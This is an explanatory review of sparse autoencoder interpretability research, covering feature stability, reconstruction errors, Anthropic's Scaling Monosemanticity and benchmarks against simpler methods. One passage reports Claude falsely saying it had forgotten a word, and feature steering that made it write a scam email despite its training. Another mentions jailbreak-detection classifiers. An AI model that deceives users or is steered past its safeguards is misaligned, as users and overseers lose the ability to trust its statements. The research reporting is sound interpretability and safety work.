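
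| SAE | L0 | Features ever active | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The standard SAE needed about two and a half times as many active features as the pure end-to-end one. The pure version's activations were much further from the original ones at every later layer, which confirmed the worry about different routes. Adding the extra term brought the errors in later layers close to those of the standard SAE. This version's features scored at least as high as standard ones in automated ratings of interpretability.

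The other SAEs took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as the standard SAE. At layer 6, the standard SAE took 4 hours 45 minutes and each of the others took more than 11 hours. Doubling the standard SAE's training data did not noticeably improve it, so extra computation alone does not explain the difference in performance.

End-to-end training made shrinkage worse. At layer 6, reconstructions averaged 92% of the original length for the standard SAE, 56% with the later-layer term and 31% for the pure end-to-end version. GPT-2 rescales each activation before a layer processes it, so its predictions can remain accurate despite the shrinkage. But the later layers then add outputs of nearly normal size to a much smaller residual stream, so their outputs make up more of the total than usual.

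Braun and colleagues anticipated an objection from Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Others had used preservation of a model's predictions to judge SAEs, while they used it as the training goal. They replied that interpretability researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of a model's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for it directly. This justifies the goal but does not show that meeting it is enough. The pure end-to-end SAE is a case of Goodhart's law, because it preserves the model's predictions well but departs from its intermediate steps.

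Pure end-to-end SAEs also failed a consistency check. When the team trained two of them from different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the selection of data, they learned quite different features. Standard SAEs and those with the later-layer term were much more consistent. One commenter wondered whether the pure version's features might still be active on the same tokens, even if their directions differed. The commenter downloaded the SAEs and reported that the overlap in tokens was also much lower, and that the original finding held.

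Other researchers decomposed different parts of the model. DeepMind's Gated SAE paper credits Kissane and colleagues with extending SAEs to the outputs of attention layers, where the features describe what a layer has gathered from earlier tokens. A transcoder replaces an MLP layer's computation. It learns to predict the layer's output from its input through a large set of sparsely active features, whereas an ordinary SAE reconstructs a single activation. With ordinary SAEs before and after an MLP, the link between two features runs through many neurons and changes with the input. A transcoder feature has one fixed set of weights for reading the MLP's input and another for writing to its output, which makes it easier to trace how features in one layer contribute to those in the next.

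### Do the same features come back?

If an SAE finds the parts a model uses, a second SAE trained the same way should find them too. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 96 TopK SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. It called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was 0.7 or more, and unstable if at most 5% did. It then compared SAE designs, all at layer 7 of GPT-2. In the table, JumpReLU uses the same function as ProLU, and variance explained is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures.

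| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The order is the reverse of OpenAI's ranking. The old design, with its shrinkage and its larger errors, gives the most reproducible features.

The unstable features matter less than you might expect from their number. Removing them did much less damage to reconstruction and prediction than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to compensate for their being active less often. Many also lie in a region of activation space that every run finds but divides into features differently. The researchers reproduced this effect with 100 artificial concepts in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the concepts in a single plane. The SAEs recovered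 the other 80 almost every time, but a feature in the shared plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The experiment shows one way instability can arise, but it doesn't establish that this explains all the instability in real models.

More training data helps, but only up to a point. In the main TopK experiment, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens had nearly as good reconstruction as the reference, but only 2% of its features closely matched the reference's. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Features that match less closely can respond to different things. In one moderately similar pair, one feature was active on medical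 words and the other on mathematical expressions and code.

Any such similarity score also needs a baseline, since among thousands of random directions some will be fairly close to any given one. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small model that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving after 20 passes through the data, when features from different seeds were no more alike than random directions. The similarity between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the same pattern when computation is limited, and recommends publishing reproducibility scores against a random baseline alongside reconstruction error.

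Features can seem interpretable and still fail this check. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. The features could still get high automated interpretability scores, but hardly any of them reappeared from one seed to the next.

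## How sparse autoencoders were judged, and the reaction to Scaling Monosemanticity

In early 2024 researchers had no agreed standard for how much an SAE could worsen a model's predictions and still count as good. On 2 February, in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Joseph Bloom (2024) released a set of SAEs that several later studies used. He described their reconstructions as "pretty good". GPT-2 small's loss was about 3.3, and it stayed below 3.6 when an SAE's output replaced the original activation.

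A commenter thought this increase was large. A gap of 0.3 is roughly the difference between Pythia 410M and Pythia 2.8B, a model from the same family that is almost seven times bigger. The probability the model typically gives the correct next token falls from about 3.7% to 2.7%. The figure was also for one SAE at a time, and errors might build up if every layer had one. Another researcher guessed that the comparison was about right, although Pythia uses different text and a different tokenizer. Bloom admitted that the gap bothered him and narrowed his claim to say that the scores were pretty good compared with his team's previous results.

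Commenters then debated whether the gap mattered. One argued that an SAE need not preserve performance on all text if researchers only want it for a narrow purpose, such as explaining one task or detecting lies. The first commenter objected that almost any decomposition reconstructs the activations well on a narrow enough set of inputs, so success there doesn't show that the features are the variables the model computes with. In this commenter's view, a model must reuse general algorithms across tasks, so an explanation that works only task by task has probably missed them. The reply was that large models might really be collections of a huge number of crude rules, and neither side could prove its case.

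### Are the errors worse than random ones?

A rise in loss does not show whether an SAE's errors are unusually harmful for their size. Wes Gurnee's post of 29 March tested this on Bloom's SAEs, using 2 million tokens of text:

1. Take an activation x and its reconstruction x̂, and measure the distance between them, ε = ‖x − x̂‖.
2. Choose a random point at the same distance ε from x.
3. Run the rest of the model from x, from x̂ and from the random point.
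4. Compute the KL divergence of each altered prediction from the original one.

The two substitutions introduced errors of the same size, but the KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times higher for the SAE's reconstruction, depending on the layer, so the damage depends on more than the size of the error. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

Gurnee ruled out shrinkage as the cause of the gap. Gurnee also ruled out a build-up of related errors across a text, because replacing the activation at a single token still produced the gap. Results varied widely between tokens. Many reconstructions were about as harmful as a random point, and many others were far worse. The same tokens tended to have the more harmful reconstructions at different layers, but they had no obvious pattern, and rare tokens were not especially affected.

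Random points may, however, be too easy a comparison. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so a random error of length ε typically has a component of only ε/√768, or about 0.036ε, along any one direction. Most of the error lies along directions in which activations rarely vary and to which later layers may not be sensitive. An SAE's errors are more likely to lie along directions the model uses.

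Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, therefore built a fairer baseline. They moved the original activation x a distance ε along x₁ − x₂, the difference between two activations from unrelated places in the data. If models store concepts as directions, this difference is a mixture of such directions. They avoided x₁ − x, which an earlier study had used, because it subtracts part of the original activation and so does extra damage. With the new baseline, the average KL divergence was generally much closer to the SAE's. For a version of the baseline built from artificial activations with realistic statistics, the two were nearly the same at layer 6 but differed considerably at other layers.

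The errors no longer looked pathological, but they still did damage. Inserting an SAE harmed the model about as much as moving the activation an equal distance along the difference between the activations of two unrelated texts.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) asked how much of an SAE's error is predictable from the activation. The toy SAE from the first section shows why some of it should be. Under a strong penalty, that SAE turned (4.2, 1.6) into (4.2, 0). If it always drops the second coordinate, its error is always (0, x₂), a linear function of the activation.

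In SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, a linear function of the activation predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length, and 15% to 72% of the variation in the error vector. Shrinkage did not explain this, so the SAEs were evidently missing whole regions of activation space. Larger SAEs also reconstructed poorly mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. In the middle layers, the part of the error that was not linearly predictable stayed about constant as the SAEs grew at a fixed L0. If that trend continues, making SAEs bigger will never remove that part of the error.

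### A task with known answers

Another way to judge an SAE is to use it on a task that researchers already understand. *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, June 2024) used indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary", and earlier work had identified the attention heads responsible.

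Three facts about the prompt describe the relevant activations well: which name is the indirect object, which is the subject, and which comes first. The researchers computed a reference vector for each possible value. The vector for "Mary" as indirect object is the average activation on prompts where Mary has that role, minus the average over all prompts. To make the model behave as if it had read "Mike" instead, they changed the activation a to

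a − v(Mary) + v(Mike)

The researchers then tried the same edits by swapping SAE features. Gated SAEs, limited to exchanging two features, came close to the reference vectors, and TopK SAEs with three active features did even better in most cases. Standard SAEs did much worse than Gated SAEs. The edits worked less well when the researchers chose features by their apparent meaning instead of by how close the swap brought the activation to its target.

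This is direct evidence that SAEs can find features a model uses, but the conditions were favourable, because the team trained the SAEs only on IOI prompts and searched for the ones that worked best for editing. The paper that preceded the post used less carefully chosen SAEs and got much worse results. The commenter's objection to narrow sets of inputs also applies here.

### Anthropic's result on Claude 3 Sonnet

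Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs for Scaling Monosemanticity, which Anthropic published on 21 May. The SAEs were trained on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet and had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Dead features made up 2% of the smallest SAE, 35% of the next and 65% of the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working features.

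Scaling Monosemanticity made two main checks on a few hand-picked features. The first was specificity, or whether the concept is present when the feature is active. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rated about 1,000 examples per feature on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, including in Russian and Greek, and on photographs of it, although the autoencoder's training data contained no images. Nearly all of its strong activations were on references to the bridge, while weak ones included other bridges and tourist sights. The second check, whether a feature is active whenever its concept appears, was harder to make.

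The second check was steering, in which the researchers fixed a feature at a chosen value while the model wrote. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Another feature was active on many kinds of programming error, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Setting it high made the model invent an error message for correct code, and setting it strongly negative made the model predict what faulty code would have output without the fault.

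Some features concerned safety. When a user asked Claude to forget a word, it falsely said it had. When a feature for inner conflict, or another for openness and honesty, was strengthened, Claude said that it could not forget the word and revealed it. Strengthening a feature for scam emails could make Claude write one despite its training.

Templeton and colleagues warned readers not to conclude much from this. A feature for deception is unsurprising in a model trained on many stories about liars, and the work did not show that any feature was useful for safety. The features were also incomplete, since Claude could name every London borough but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. The researchers estimated that capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take an SAE with around a billion working features. Finding every feature with current methods would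 take far more computing power than training the model. They also had no real measure of success, because reconstruction and sparsity are only proxies for interpretability.

### The reaction on the Forum

Stephen Casper, a researcher who had long argued that interpretability should prove itself on practical tasks, had published ten predictions about the paper on 5 May. By his count it met three, those to which he had given the highest probabilities:

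- people would inspect examples and find the features meaningful (99%)
- Anthropic would steer the model with hand-picked features (95%)
- there would be a selected demonstration of a useful type of task (80%)

Most of the other seven required SAEs to do something useful at least as well as existing methods, such as removing a harmful behaviour (25%), fine-tuning a model (20%) or detecting unusual inputs (15%).

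Casper wrote that the paper had fallen short of expectations, with a score of −0.74. He awarded 1 − p for each prediction that came true and −p for each that did not, where p was the probability he had given it. The three successes added 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.26, and the seven failures subtracted 1. The total equals the number of predictions met, 3, minus the number his probabilities implied, 3.74. A shortfall of less than one prediction is weak evidence that the paper fell short, so the critique depends on the missing comparisons.

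Casper praised the experiments but called many of them cherry-picked. He also raised the possibility of "safety washing", or presenting research as safety work mainly to improve a company's image. As evidence that publicity had consequences, he cited a policy memo in which a venture capital firm claimed that recent progress had solved the "black box" problem. Several readers replied that the firm was to blame, since Anthropic had stated plainly how much remained to be done. Casper accepted these points as "basically fair", but still thought that broad claims about interpretable features encouraged the misunderstanding.

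Another commenter asked why steering did not count as a practical task. Casper replied that Anthropic had found features first and then shown what they could do. He said a stronger test would start from a list of desired changes and compare SAEs with other ways of making them. He conceded that a fair comparison would be hard because SAEs require so much up-front training. Others defended the paper, arguing that learning whether SAEs work in large models is valuable in itself and that outsiders could not have run the experiment.

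Scaling Monosemanticity included one small comparison between SAE features and directions found without an SAE. For a few concepts, Templeton and colleagues subtracted the activations on negative examples from those on positive ones, using the same handful of examples that had led them to the SAE feature. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions, and most failed to steer the model as intended. The team said it was unclear whether the SAE features' advantage would matter in practice, where people can often collect more examples.

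Joel Burget raised more technical doubts. Up to 300 features were active, well above the 20 to 100 Burget had seen recommended, and a list that long is a poor description of what a model is thinking. At low activation levels, many examples were irrelevant or only vaguely related to the feature, so Burget would trust only the strongest activations, a small fraction of the total. A supposed Rwanda feature was not active on the word "Rwanda". The work also covered only one layer, so a full account of the model might mean repeating it a hundred times. One researcher replied that the true number of active concepts might be high, and that weak activations might reflect messiness in the model rather than a fault in the SAE.

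Seth Herd asked how this work would help align an AI more capable than people. A feature for biological weapons could be active in a system planning to make them or in one trying to prevent them. An AI doing cancer research would have to think about viruses and death all the time. Herd suggested that researchers would need to identify the causal relations between concepts as well as the concepts themselves, or could use interpretability to check that a model's written reasoning is honest. Another commenter agreed that single features were of little use, but thought finding them was a necessary step towards tracing chains of features. A third hoped that developers could find and amplify a feature for honesty. Anthropic's example of the forgotten word is a small success of this kind, but it involved only one prompt and does not show the side effects.

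Casper became more hopeful. Later in 2024, a forecasting site gave a 63% chance that SAEs or a similar method would beat the alternatives on a practical task within a year, and he thought this too low. On Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, traders bet on whether researchers would achieve eight of the ten items on his original list by 26 May 2025 in a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. The market's creator asked for evidence that they had, then settled it as "no".

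### Tests against simpler methods

The comparisons that Casper wanted arrived in 2025. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering for 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from the published labels of SAE features, so every concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it. The competing methods learned from up to 144 examples per concept.

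The detection score is the chance that a text containing the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The researchers combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights.

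| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means, the method behind the refusal direction, detected concepts best and steered better than SAEs. Its steering score was still low, so its success with refusal does not extend to every concept. In the last row, choosing SAE features from the examples almost closed the gap in detection, which shows that poor labels caused much of the SAEs' trouble there. Choosing features this way did not improve steering.

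Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that better labels could help with steering too. They matched features to the tags users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept up to 50 of the best matches from each site. On several sites, steering with these features came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, though it remained below prompting. This is only a partial rebuttal, because they selected features that matched a tag well, whereas the SAE may have no good feature for the particular concept someone wants to steer towards.

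Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had developed the Gated SAE, reported disappointing results with SAEs in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained classifiers to detect harmful requests from Gemma 2 9B's activations, then tested them on different data with new jailbreaks. They expected a classifier based on a few SAE features to do better on the new data because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. Instead, an ordinary linear classifier on the full activation was nearly perfect. A classifier using one SAE feature could not fit the training data. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear classifier on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of this gap.

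The SAEs helped the team notice accidental formatting differences between its harmful and harmless prompts. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simpler methods could expose such flaws about as well. They added in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that reconstruction loss, the measure used to compare new designs, might be a poor guide to usefulness. The DeepMind team deprioritised SAE research and suggested that the field had invested too much in it, but kept SAEs as a tool for exploring unexplained behaviour.

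Sam Marks objected that the experiment was a poor test of SAEs, because even a perfect set of features might not make a classifier with few inputs generalise better than one with many. This objection does not apply to the team's finding that a linear classifier given the SAE's whole reconstruction also did significantly worse on the new data than one given the original activation. The SAE had therefore discarded relevant information. Neel Nanda, a member of the team, said that the decision rested on several failed attempts at practical tasks and on the known faults of SAEs, and that this experiment was only one factor.

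Marks had never expected SAEs to give a complete account of a model, and thought that people who had should now change their minds. He valued SAEs for cases where someone knows what is wrong with a model but has no data that isolates the problem. In 2024 Marks and colleagues had used SAE features to stop a classifier from relying on gender when predicting professions from biographies, without any examples that separated gender from profession. Simply deleting certain words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks said this made him less confident that the method would succeed on harder problems, though he still thought few other techniques could even attempt them.
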